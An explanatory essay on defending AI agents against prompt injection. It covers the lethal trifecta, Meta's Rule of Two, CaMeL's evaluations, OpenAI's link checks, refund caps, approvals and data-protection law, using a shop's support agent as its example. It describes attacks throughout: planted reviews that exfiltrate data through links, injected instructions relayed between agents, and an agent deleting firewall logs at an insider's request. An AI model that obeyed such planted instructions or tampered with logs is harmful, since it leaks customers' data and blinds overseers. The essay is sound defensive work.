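An agent that can both read product reviews from strangers and open customer records is much more dangerous than an agent that can do only one of these. Some security researchers therefore restrict combinations of access instead of judging each resource by itself. An operator who follows them may give an agent private data as long as the agent lacks another kind of access that an attacker would need, such as the ability to read strangers' text.

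### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can use the untrusted content to instruct the model to send them the private data. The operator can prevent this theft by removing any one of the three.

The ability to communicate is the hardest to recognise, because a tool that loads an image or offers the user a link can carry data out. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found all three properties, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors usually fixed the problem by blocking the route by which data could leave, as Salesforce did after two of the attacks through its lead forms. But no vendor can do this for people who combine tools from different sources. Even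 a single tool may have all three properties, as did one GitHub connector that could read bug reports from strangers, open private projects and publish changes.

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. In the Instagram takeovers, strangers got an assistant to change who controlled an account, and it didn't have to reveal anything private to do so. Meta had published a broader rule less than six months before those attacks began. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

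- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering anything outside the conversation, such as a booking or a file. If a task needs all three properties and the operator can't split it into sessions that each start with an empty context, Meta says the agent must be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or through "another reliable means of validation".

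Meta's main example is an email assistant that obeys a spam message and forwards the user's inbox to the sender. The developer can remove the assistant's exposure to untrusted input (A) by letting it read only mail from trusted senders, or its access to private data (B) by running it without the real mailbox. To restrict its ability to communicate externally (C), the developer can let it write only to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft.

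Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule as the best practical advice available, but objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", although an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system as well as private data. An agent without B can therefore change only things that don't matter, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

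Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection but makes the properties overlap. A refund tool is a sensitive system and also changes state, so it gives the agent both B and C. If a stranger can write to that agent, the agent has all three properties with only one tool.

### Applying the rule to an agent that answers strangers

A public-facing agent always has property A, because people the operator has not vetted write to it or supply the text it reads. If it also answers them, it has property C. Counting each property as 1 if the agent has it and 0 if it doesn't, the rule requires

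A + B + C ≤ 2, and with A = 1 and C = 1 this gives B = 0.

The shop's support agent could then read the catalogue and published help pages, but not look up orders or issue refunds. This is the public-only reading of the exposure rule, which the trifecta also supports for private data.

The trifecta is more permissive than the Rule of Two when the agent doesn't reply. Under the trifecta, the agent that sorts complaint forms into six folders could consult the customer table, because it has no way to pass on what it reads. A literal reading of the Rule of Two forbids this, because moving a form into a folder changes state. That seems too strict if the worst possible result is a wrongly filed complaint.

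Meta applies its own rule less literally. One of its examples is a public-facing travel assistant that searches the web and has the user's private information. Meta counts this as A and B. It restricts C by asking a person to confirm every booking or payment and by limiting which web addresses the assistant may open. The assistant still replies to the user, but Meta evidently doesn't count the reply as external communication, probably because the private information belongs to the person who receives it.

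This suggests a more precise test than counting properties. Let Readers(v) be the set of people who may see a piece of data v. If the model has received v₁ to vₙ, its reply may go to requester r only if

r ∈ Readers(v₁) ∩ … ∩ Readers(vₙ).

Whether data counts as private depends on who receives it. A reply to a logged-in customer can draw on her own order, which she is already allowed to see, but not on her neighbour's. Answering her from her own records therefore doesn't require an exception to the trifecta rule. The table compares this interpretation of "private" with the literal one.

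| What the shop's agent can do | Every reply counts as external communication | Only a reply to someone not entitled to the data counts |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from the public catalogue | Allowed | Allowed |
| Answer from any customer's order | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| Answer from the requester's own orders | Needs approval | Allowed |
| Answer from the requester's own orders and from reviews | Needs approval | Allowed if the reply can't send data to a reviewer |
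| Issue refunds | Needs approval | Needs approval, or a payment service that decides what the shop owes |

For a shop, the difference between the two interpretations matters most in the third row. For the agent to qualify, software outside the model has to establish who the customer is and withhold everyone else's orders, which is what customer-specific credentials are for. The combination rule therefore depends on access control and does not replace it.

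Letting the agent read reviews brings back the danger, because a reviewer could plant an instruction telling the agent to put the customer's address into an image link, as in ForcedLeak. The shop can prevent this by showing the agent's replies as plain text or by having a separate agent read the reviews.

Human approval also works differently when the user is a stranger. If a planted review has steered the agent, the customer can notice the mistake and refuse. But if the customer is the attacker, he will approve his own refund, just as the impostor in AppOmni's BodySnatcher demonstration could approve the agent's changes. The shop's staff or its payment service therefore has to approve refunds. Meta warns that even honest users may confirm a warning without reading it, and that approval is poorly suited to background work.

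An agent may change its combination of properties during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first searches the web without private access, then permanently loses its ability to communicate and gains access to internal systems. A support chat can't use this arrangement because it has to answer the customer at the end. It is easier to remove private access altogether, as OpenAI's Atlas browser does in "logged out mode", where the agent acts without the user's accounts.

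### Designs that separate planning from outside text

Other designs let an agent keep more access but limit what untrusted text can make it do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six such patterns, all based on the principle that untrusted text a model has read must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They apply the patterns to ten kinds of agent, including a furniture shop's support chatbot.

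The proposed design for the chatbot is an action selector. The model matches the customer's message to an item on a fixed list, such as a link to the last order or to the page for changing a password. Ordinary software then performs the action and shows the result to the customer, but not to the model. A manipulated message can at most make the model select a different item, so the agent is safe if every item would be safe for that customer to use directly. However, the chatbot fails whenever a customer asks something its developers didn't foresee.

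Removing the customer's message early allows more natural answers. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to get him a large discount. The model turns his request into a database search for current offers. The software then deletes his message, and the model writes its answer from the search results alone. His text can still affect what the model searches for, but not how it presents the price. Without his message, the chatbot may also leave out something he wanted in the answer.

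These two patterns can restrain a dishonest requester. The other four are mainly for an honest requester whose agent reads someone else's text.

The simplest pattern is a fixed plan, in which the agent chooses its tool calls before it reads any outside data. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to his boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. Instructions hidden in a calendar entry can't add another email, but they can change the content of the planned one. The pattern also fails when the right next step depends on what the agent finds.

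In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon tested attacks that change a detail of a planned action. Some of their 90 cases are refund disputes on an online marketplace. In one, the platform's order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer submits evidence for a refund of $1,074.99. The agent has to issue a refund either way, so a list of permitted tools doesn't stop it from paying too much. Two defences that compare tool calls with a plan or policy blocked 0% to 9.7% of the harmful calls that two models attempted. A fixed plan is therefore likely to give little protection to a shop that lets its agent set the refund amount.

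Another pattern gives each outside document to a separate copy of the model and restricts what that copy can answer. For example, the shop could have a separate copy read each review and answer only yes or no to whether the lamp is faulty, and ordinary software could count the answers. An instruction planted in one review could then falsify that copy's answer but couldn't affect the others. This only works for jobs that divide neatly into small questions.

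A more flexible pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. The privileged model reads the requester's message and chooses the tool calls, but never sees outside text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model can then have the software email VAR1 to someone without seeing its contents. An attacker can still manipulate the quarantined model, so VAR1 may contain a false summary or the wrong email address.

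### A shop request in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, extends this two-model design to deal with the false address. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and attaches two labels to every value. "Sources" records where the value came from, and "Readers" records who may see it. Before each tool call, the operator's rules check these labels and allow or deny the call.

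Suppose a customer's lamp has broken, and she asks the shop's agent to send her order details to the repair firm that reviewers recommend. The privileged model sees her message and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a program like this:

```
order   = latest_order()
reviews = product_reviews(order.product)
address = quarantined_model("Find the repair firm's email", reviews)
send_email(to=address, body=order.details)
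```

The interpreter runs the first line and labels the order as coming from the shop's database and readable only by the customer and the shop. It labels the reviews as written by members of the public and readable by anyone. In the third line, the quarantined model extracts an email address from the reviews, and the address inherits their label. The last line would send the customer's order details to that address.

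The shop might have a rule that private data may only go to its permitted readers, and another that an email address must come from a trusted source. This call violates both, so the interpreter blocks it.

Suppose one review contains an instruction to send the customer's entire order history to an attacker. An ordinary agent with an email tool might send it. In CaMeL, only the quarantined model reads the review, and it has neither the order history nor a tool for sending email. It could return the attacker's address instead of the repair firm's, but CaMeL's rules would block the email.

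They would also block it if the address really belonged to the repair firm. The shop could show the customer the address and let her approve the email, but she may not know whether the firm is genuine. If she asked for a summary of the reviews in the chat instead, CaMeL would allow it, and a planted review could still make the summary misleading.

Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL also assumes the user's request is trustworthy. If a stranger asks the shop's agent for every customer's orders, the privileged model may write a program that fetches them. The Readers labels could still stop the reply, but only if the shop applies its rules to replies and takes the requester's identity from the login. For a support chat, making the database refuse the lookup is simpler.

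Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL to check the whole program before any of it runs. The shop could require, for example, that every refund comes after a check that the warehouse has received the parcel. If the program breaks this rule, the privileged model gets an explanation and writes another program. Checking first avoids running a program that would fail at the last step.

### How many tasks CaMeL completes

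The original 2025 evaluation of CaMeL used AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in office work, banking, travel and workplace chat. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, summarise it as showing that CaMeL was much more secure than several simpler defences, with a comparatively small drop in completed tasks. Ilia Shumailov, who co-wrote the 2026 paper, also helped design CaMeL.

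Later tests confirm the security but find a much larger drawback. Zhang and colleagues ran CaMeL with five models and wrote its rules themselves. In *MetaPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, both to run the agent and to write the attacks, which it revised up to 12 times. Their tasks came from AppWorld, which simulates everyday phone and web apps, and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a further test on newly written cases. The attack success rates below are shares of attacked runs or cases. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the agent requests the harmful tool call, even if the call then fails.

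| Test | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 17.0% | 1.3% | 95.3% | 13.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, AppWorld | 50.0% | 0.0% | 82.5% | 33.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, Terminal-Bench | 44.4% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 0.0% |
| *The Devil is in the Context* | 17.5% | 2.5% | Not compared here | 27.5% |

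An agent that completes few tasks also gives an attacker few opportunities. In the runs by Zhang and colleagues that contained attacks, undefended agents completed 83.7% of tasks and CaMeL agents 13.9%. There were therefore about 20 successful attacks for every 100 completed tasks without CaMeL and about 9 with it. By this rough measure, CaMeL roughly halved the risk per completed task, a much smaller reduction than the fall from 17.0% to 1.3%. On AppWorld, inactivity alone can't explain the zeros from Wang and colleagues, because the agent still completed a third of the tasks. But they caution that their CaMeL results also reflect limitations in how they delivered the attacks.

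Peters-Gill and colleagues report results more favourable to CaMeL. They compared agents with and without it on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, which covers industrial equipment maintenance. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They left out the operator's rules, which might have blocked more tasks. They also described the format of every tool's output in advance, because the privileged model has to write its program before it sees any results.

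Most failures happened, as in simpler fixed plans, because the agent discovered halfway through that it needed a step its program didn't contain. Others happened when a tool returned data for a slightly different machine or period than the one requested, and the program continued without detecting the mismatch. A support agent would often face both problems, for example when a customer asks about one missing parcel and the order turns out to have been split into two.

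Model strength probably explains part of the difference between these results, and the type of task explains some of the rest. On a command line, the next command usually depends on the output of the last one, so it isn't surprising that CaMeL completed no tasks on Terminal-Bench. If the 13.4-point loss carried over to the shop, about 134 more of its 1,000 daily conversations would end without a solution. The shop might accept that if its staff could take over those conversations, but it could hardly accept completion rates of 13% or 34%.

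Wang and colleagues tested other defences on VitaBench, which simulates customer service in food delivery, shops and travel, but they have no result there for CaMeL, because it would not work with the software that plays the customer. That result would have been the most relevant one for the shop. The failure may be a technical problem with that test, but CaMeL does suit support chats poorly, because the customer adds information as the conversation goes on and the agent would need to keep writing new programs. In the two tests it could run, CaMeL used 2.3 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, which roughly means 2.3 times the model costs.

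Filters preserve far more usefulness. With one that removes suspected injections from tool results, 6.6% of the attacks by Zhang and colleagues succeeded, and agents completed 98.0% of tasks when not under attack. But a defence that includes this filter failed against 22.9% of Wang and colleagues' adaptive attacks in AppWorld. For a shop choosing between filters and limits on combined access, it matters a great deal whether attackers will study its defences.

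### Attacks that CaMeL doesn't stop

CaMeL can fail when several agents work together, even if each of them uses it. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up one agent to read a database, another to send messages and a third to coordinate them. A user asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One database entry contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent did not follow the instruction, but copied it, along with the summary, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a program that also emailed the data to the outsider.

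In a larger test based on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of attacked tasks without CaMeL and in 0.2% when each agent used it separately. Every remaining success involved outside text that one agent had passed to another as part of an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues then made the agents send instructions and data separately, and no attack succeeded. With this change, the share of tasks completed on AssetOpsBench fell by another 3.2 percentage points. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test even without CaMeL, so the attacks were probably too weak to show much about the newest models.

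CaMeL also depends on its labels being right. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which develops a mathematical model of how information moves through agents, finds gaps in them. Peters-Gill and colleagues explain that if a program changes a delivery date only when a review contains a certain word, CaMeL in some cases still labels the date as trusted, even though it depends on the review. A second gap arises when CaMeL retries a program that its rules have blocked, because the pattern of failures can reveal information.

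Untrusted data can also determine which of the program's existing steps runs. If the plan is to offer a replacement when the courier reports a parcel lost and an apology otherwise, a false report of loss gets the customer a replacement. CaMeL permits this because both outcomes were in the plan. Tracking the sources of data cannot establish whether a courier who is entitled to report a loss is telling the truth.

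### OpenAI's checks on links

OpenAI restricts combinations more narrowly. It lets ChatGPT have both what it calls a source (untrusted content) and a sink (an action that could do harm), and puts a check at the sink. According to OpenAI, most attacks on ChatGPT try to make it send something from the conversation to a third party, and the model usually refuses. When it doesn't, a control called Safe Url is supposed to detect web addresses that would carry this information out. It then blocks the request or shows the user what ChatGPT would send and asks for confirmation.

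OpenAI prefers this to relying on filters because successful attacks increasingly resemble ordinary messages. Its example, which outside researchers reported in 2025, is a planted email about a company restructuring. The email claimed that the assistant was authorised to look up an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system. It worked in 50% of tests with one particular user request. A filter would have to detect that the claim was false, often without the necessary context.

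An attacker can steal a customer's postcode by getting an agent to open a web address on the attacker's site with the postcode at the end. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted sites doesn't solve this. Many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link can start on a trusted site and end on the attacker's. ForcedLeak exploited a different weakness of such lists, a trusted domain that had expired.

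OpenAI checks the exact address instead. A separate program with no access to anyone's conversations explores the public web, as a search engine does, and records the addresses it finds. The agent may automatically open any address in this record, since an address that was already public is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. The address ending in a customer's postcode would normally not be in the record, so the agent would have to find another page, or the user would see a warning that the link might share information from the conversation.

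The check limits users much less than CaMeL does, because the agent can still plan freely and read whatever it finds. But new or personalised pages are often missing from the record, so harmless links will also cause warnings. OpenAI acknowledges that frequent warnings teach people to click through them, which was one of its reasons for rejecting strict lists of sites. Neither of its two articles reports how often the check stops an attack or interrupts an honest request.

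A public page can pass the check and still contain false information or a prompt injection. An attacker who had published several pages in advance could in principle learn a little from which of them the agent opened. The check also has to run before the computer looks up the site's name, because in SalesBleed the data escaped during that lookup, before any page had opened. The check covers only web addresses, so the shop would need separate controls for email and refunds.

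A link check is worth having if the shop's agent reads reviews, because the check makes it harder for a reviewer to steal an honest customer's data. It does not stop a dishonest customer who asks for someone else's order, because the agent gives him the data directly in its reply.

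## Limiting the loss instead of the access

For some refund claims, such as the one about the broken mug, the shop has no record to check, so whoever decides them will sometimes believe a liar. Access controls don't solve this, because some of the people asking deserve a refund. The shop can instead let its agent keep the refund tool and limit the losses from false claims.

### The comparison with a support worker

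In March 2026, OpenAI argued for this approach by comparing an agent to a human support worker. The worker acts for an employer but spends the day with outsiders, who may claim that a refund never arrived or threaten harm if they don't get one. The employer's software caps what each customer can receive and flags messages that look like phishing, whatever the worker believes.

OpenAI says that systems designed this way have worked against both prompt injection and attempts to deceive people, but it gives no figures. It reasons that the best attacks on agents now resemble the tricks con artists play on people, so measures that contain one should also contain the other.

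Operators who cap the loss from a tool stop applying the direct-call reading of the exposure rule to that tool. Instead, they decide how much they are willing to lose.

### A refund cap in numbers

Suppose the payment service rejects any refund above $50. If strangers make n attempts to get a refund they aren't owed, each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each success pays c, then

expected loss = n × p × c.

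With 10,000 attempts and a 1% success rate, the shop loses 10,000 × 0.01 × $50 = $5,000. If somebody finds a message that works 80% of the time and others copy it, the same 10,000 attempts cost the shop $400,000. The attacks that carried over from Claude Opus 4.5 to other models showed that a rate of 80% is high but possible. The $50 cap applies in both cases, but the loss grows eightyfold because the success rate does, and the shop can't know that rate in advance.

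A daily limit on total refunds makes the loss depend less on the success rate. Suppose the agent normally issues 40 refunds a day averaging $25, or $1,000 in all, and the shop sets the daily limit at D = $2,000. Over T days, the expected loss is at most the smaller of n × p × c and D × T. The table assumes that attempts arrive evenly and fraudsters can use up the whole limit.

| How the 10,000 attempts arrive | 1% succeed, no daily limit | 1% succeed, daily limit | 80% succeed, no daily limit | 80% succeed, daily limit |
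|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in one day | $5,000 | $2,000 | $400,000 | $2,000 |
| 1,000 a day for 10 days | $5,000 | $5,000 | $400,000 | $20,000 |
| 100 a day for 100 days | $5,000 | $5,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 |

The daily limit almost eliminates the loss from a fraudster in a hurry, but a patient one still gets half of what he would have taken without it. How soon the shop notices the fraud therefore matters as much as how high it sets the limit.

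The daily limit also means an attacker could block refunds for honest customers. At an 80% success rate, about 50 attempts use up the $2,000, and somebody with a grudge could do that every morning. Once refunds reach the limit, the software should pass further requests to staff instead of refusing them. A limit per customer avoids this problem, but only if fraudsters can't easily open new accounts.

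Linking refunds to real purchases reduces the loss further. The payment service could allow one refund per order, never above the price paid, and send it only to the card that paid. Someone with ten orders of $50 could then recover at most $500, however many messages they sent. To take $400,000 at $50 a time, fraudsters would need to place and pay for 8,000 orders. They could still get a refund and keep the goods. Gift cards aren't linked to an earlier payment, so a shop that lets its agent issue them depends much more on the caps.

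Whether the remaining risk is worth taking depends partly on how much the agent saves. If each refund costs $5 in staff time when a person handles it, the agent saves $200 a day, or $73,000 a year. That would cover about 36 days a year of fraudsters taking the full $2,000. A shop that expects fewer such days would save money overall, even though the refund tool would never be safe for strangers to use directly.

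### How far an agent resembles a human clerk

OpenAI doesn't provide a measured rate at which customers deceive human support staff, so its comparison doesn't show whether an agent is easier to fool than the person it replaces. A shop could test this by sending the same invented complaints to its clerks and its agent, under the same refund rules, and counting the unjustified refunds.

Even if clerks and the agent were equally easy to fool, the agent could lose the shop far more money because it works faster. It might get through 10,000 fraudulent requests overnight. If the shop had 20 clerks who each handled 60 conversations a day, the same requests would take all of them more than eight days, and their manager would notice the queue long before they finished.

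The agent also has the same weaknesses in every conversation. Suppose a lie has a 10% chance of working on each of 20 clerks, independently of the others. A fraudster who tries it on all of them fools about two. Every session of the agent uses the same model and instructions, so in the extreme case a lie works in all sessions or in none. Each lie still has a 10% chance of working, but a fraudster who tries 22 different lies has a 90% chance of finding at least one that works in every session. Finding a lie that works on all 20 clerks would be far harder. Real models vary somewhat from one run to the next, so the difference is smaller in practice.

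Clerks also talk to each other, and the third one to hear the same story about a broken mug may mention it at lunch. Each of the agent's sessions normally starts without any knowledge of the others, so the shop would need separate software to spot the repetition.

The agent has some advantages over a person. Nobody can bribe it, its operator can easily keep a full record of what it was told, and a correction to its instructions takes effect in every session at once. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist deception better than a person would, though it concedes that using such a model isn't always feasible or cost-effective. A shop that chose a cheap model for its support chat shouldn't count on that resistance to deception.

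OpenAI's post about its Atlas browser likened prompt injection to online scams. In response, The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison misleading. Con artists exploit inattention, trust and time pressure, and a company can train people to resist them. Prompt injection exploits a technical weakness, since a model can't reliably tell its user's commands from an attacker's, and The Decoder argues that OpenAI has to find the fix. It objects that the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or at least makes it seem acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do too.

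The Decoder is right that clerks and models differ. A clerk who finds an order to pay $50 in a customer's letter knows that the customer wrote it, but a model may treat the order as the shop's own. However, the complaint about responsibility is weaker against the March article, which puts the duty to limit the damage on whoever builds the system. A $50 cap in the payment service also works equally well whether a clerk was careless or a model confused two kinds of text. The difference matters more when the shop has to estimate its losses below the cap. Employers have long experience of how often customers fool their staff, but they can't use it to predict how often future prompt injections will work.

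### Harms that a cap doesn't contain

A cap works well when the harm comes in small, similar amounts and the shop itself can pay for it. It doesn't suit disclosures of private data. If the agent gives a woman's new address to a violent former partner, the first disclosure does all the harm and the shop can't take the information back, so even a cap of one such disclosure a day would be unacceptable.

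A limit on lookups still helps against bulk theft. Suppose the shop has 200,000 customers, its honest customers need 1,000 order lookups a day, and the database allows 2,000. A thief who can make the agent open any order gets about 1,000 records a day, so copying the whole table takes at least 200 days instead of a few hours. That gives the shop time to notice, but it doesn't protect the customers whose records the thief has already copied.

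*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the security group OWASP, covers the harm that results when developers give a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. It lists monitoring and rate limits separately from the measures that prevent this harm. These two only limit the damage, and a rate limit does so partly by giving the operator more time to discover what is happening.

| Harm | What a limit achieves | What it leaves |
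|---|---|---|
| Unjustified refunds | A maximum loss for each day | The total loss until somebody notices |
| Theft of the customer table | Copying takes months instead of hours | Every record already copied |
| Disclosure of one person's address | Nothing, if one lookup is enough | The whole harm |
| Account takeover | Fewer lost accounts each day | The whole harm to each owner |
| Fraudulent email in the shop's name | Fewer recipients | Losses among those who believed it |

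Account takeovers have no built-in limit either, as the thousands of lost Instagram accounts showed. But a shop can make some of them reversible. When someone asks to change the email address on an account, the software could notify the old address and wait 48 hours before making the change, so that the owner can cancel it. This doesn't help an owner who no longer reads that mailbox, and it makes an honest customer wait two days. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and choosing safeguards accordingly. By those criteria, a delay is much easier to justify for a change of email address than for a small refund.

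### Approvals

An operator can also have a person approve each risky action. The joint guidance calls for approval before any high-impact action, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. It also says the system's designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decides this for itself can skip the step. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends approval before an agent sends external email, deletes data, changes permissions, runs code or takes any financial or irreversible action. Under that recommendation, every refund in the shop would need approval.

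Reviewers can check a normal day's 40 refunds in 80 minutes, at two minutes each. But if the copied attack gets the agent to request 8,000 refunds in a day, checking them would take about 267 hours. A rate limit therefore has to apply before requests reach the reviewers, or the backlog will push them to approve requests without reading them. If they wrongly approved one in ten, the shop would lose $40,000, unless the daily limit also covered the refunds they approved.

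A shop could reduce the work by requiring approval only for amounts above $20. Fraudsters who learned of the threshold would ask for $19, but the daily limit would still apply.

The joint guidance suggests that several agents could approve actions with moderate stakes, with a human added for high stakes. This is cheaper than human review, but it's a weak control if the approving agents use the same model, because a message that works on the first agent may work on the others. It may work even on a different model, since attacks can transfer between models. Like a human approver, an approving agent also needs information that the first agent didn't supply, such as the warehouse's record of returned parcels.

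### Monitoring

Limiting the rate of loss helps only if someone eventually stops the loss. David C of the NCSC recommends that operators establish what normal use looks like and log enough to recognise departures from it, which may mean logging everything the model receives and produces. The joint guidance recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

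The shop normally issues about two refunds an hour. It could have the payment service suspend the agent's refund tool after ten refunds in one hour, until a person has reviewed them. With the $50 cap, a fast attack would cost at most $500 before the suspension. The patient fraudster in the last row of the refund table would get only three or four refunds an hour, too few to trigger the suspension. But refunds would reach the daily limit day after day, which should prompt someone to investigate.

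An attack can look legitimate in the logs, because the agent uses valid credentials even when someone is manipulating it. The joint guidance describes an invented company whose purchasing agent has broad access to its finances. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The records show a trusted agent making each change, so the company takes longer to notice. The shop should therefore check refunds against other evidence, such as returned parcels and customer complaints.

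The agent must not be able to alter its own records either. In another example from the guidance, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The guidance recommends that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them.

Failed attacks cost money too. The 6,000 attempts on the email agent Fiu cost $500 in model fees. At that rate, 10,000 attempts on the shop would cost about $830 even if none succeeded, and an agent that calls several tools for each message could cost far more. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre calls such attacks "denial of wallet" and recommends caps on tool calls, retries and spending. These caps work much better than caps on disclosure because the shop loses only its own money.

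### What official guidance requires

None of the main guidance documents adopts the exposure rule, though several include parts of it. David C comes closest by equating the impact of a prompt injection with direct access to the agent's tools, but he doesn't conclude that every tool must be safe for direct public use. His test is whether the system can tolerate the risk that remains after other precautions. If it can't, a language model may be the wrong choice. A shop could apply that test to each tool, accepting a capped refund tool but deciding that no language model should be able to change who controls an account.

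David C bases his practical steps on *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a specification from the European standards body ETSI. It sets out 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal. That December, ETSI published a European Standard on the same subject, *EN 304 223* (2025). It requires operators to keep an inventory of their systems and the connections between them, which is close to the list of everything the shop's agent can reach. Operators must also give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and assess the risk of each permission.

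The standard gives operators considerable discretion over that risk. They have to consider factors including cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance" when applying controls, and ETSI acknowledges that AI systems will still carry a higher level of risk. An operator who capped the agent's losses and documented the reasons could probably satisfy this part of the standard. But operators also have to tell users about any threat that developers can't remove. For the shop, that could mean displaying a warning beside the chat box that prompt injection might expose customers' orders, which few shops would want to do.

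OWASP's advice on excessive agency is closer to the direct-call reading. OWASP recommends that the systems behind an agent check every request themselves and carry it out with that user's rights, instead of relying on the model to decide what is allowed. One of its examples is an assistant that summarises email but can also send it. A developer could remove the sending function, give the assistant read-only access to the mailbox or have the user approve each message. Limiting how many emails the assistant can send would only reduce the damage.

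In its 2025 list, OWASP already told developers not to treat system prompts as secret. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with OWASP, reports that the 2026 list gives the same advice about tool descriptions and other hidden text. This amounts to the exposure rule for the agent's instructions, but not for the databases and payment systems behind it. The 2026 list also ranks excessive agency third among the risks, up from sixth in 2025.

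The joint guidance restricts agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is stricter in some respects than either reading of the exposure rule, but it also describes in detail how to protect agents with more access. In one example, an agent sorts support tickets and looks up account information. The company checks permissions only when the system starts, so an attacker who takes over a scheduling component can use the outdated approvals to reach account-management functions, and then the agents that handle billing and refunds. To prevent this, the guidance calls for a central service to check identity and permission for every request.

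Until security practices and standards mature, the six agencies want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. This partly supports OpenAI's approach, which also assumes that some failures will happen. But the agencies want a company to start with low-risk tasks and extend the agent's access gradually, whereas a loss cap could make a broader tool seem acceptable from the first day. In August, after an agent acted unexpectedly, the Australian Signals Directorate also recommended that a person review, approve and monitor what agents do.

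SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reported in February that a new NIST programme would develop standards and guidance on agents' identity, security and ability to work together. The law firm Pillsbury said the programme was in its early stages and expected it to cover misuse and privilege escalation, in which someone gains more access than they should have. Neither the programme's launch nor NIST's separate request for information set a rule for what a public-facing agent may reach.

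### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, applies to a shop that handles the personal data of customers there. Article 32 requires a level of security "appropriate to the risk". To decide what is appropriate, the shop must consider the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purpose of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. The article covers accidental disclosure as well as unlawful access, so it applies whether an attacker tricked the agent or the agent made a mistake.

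Article 32 also doesn't require operators to follow the exposure rule and treat everything an agent can reach as public. An expensive control against a remote and minor risk may not be necessary. But what counts is the risk to the people whose data the shop holds. ETSI lets an operator refer to its own tolerance for risk, and a shop may decide it can afford to lose $2,000 on a bad day. It can't use the same reasoning to accept 40 leaked home addresses, because its customers bear that loss.

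Cost also affects which controls the shop can leave out. A shop that gave its support agent the whole customer table and relied on a rate limit to slow theft would struggle to show that this was appropriate, because filtering the database by customer would be a much stronger control at modest cost. For customer data, Article 32 may therefore lead to nearly the same result as the direct-call reading, although a regulator would reach it by weighing the risks of the particular system. The shop has more freedom with its own refund money, where a cap can be a reasonable substitute for verifying every customer's claim.
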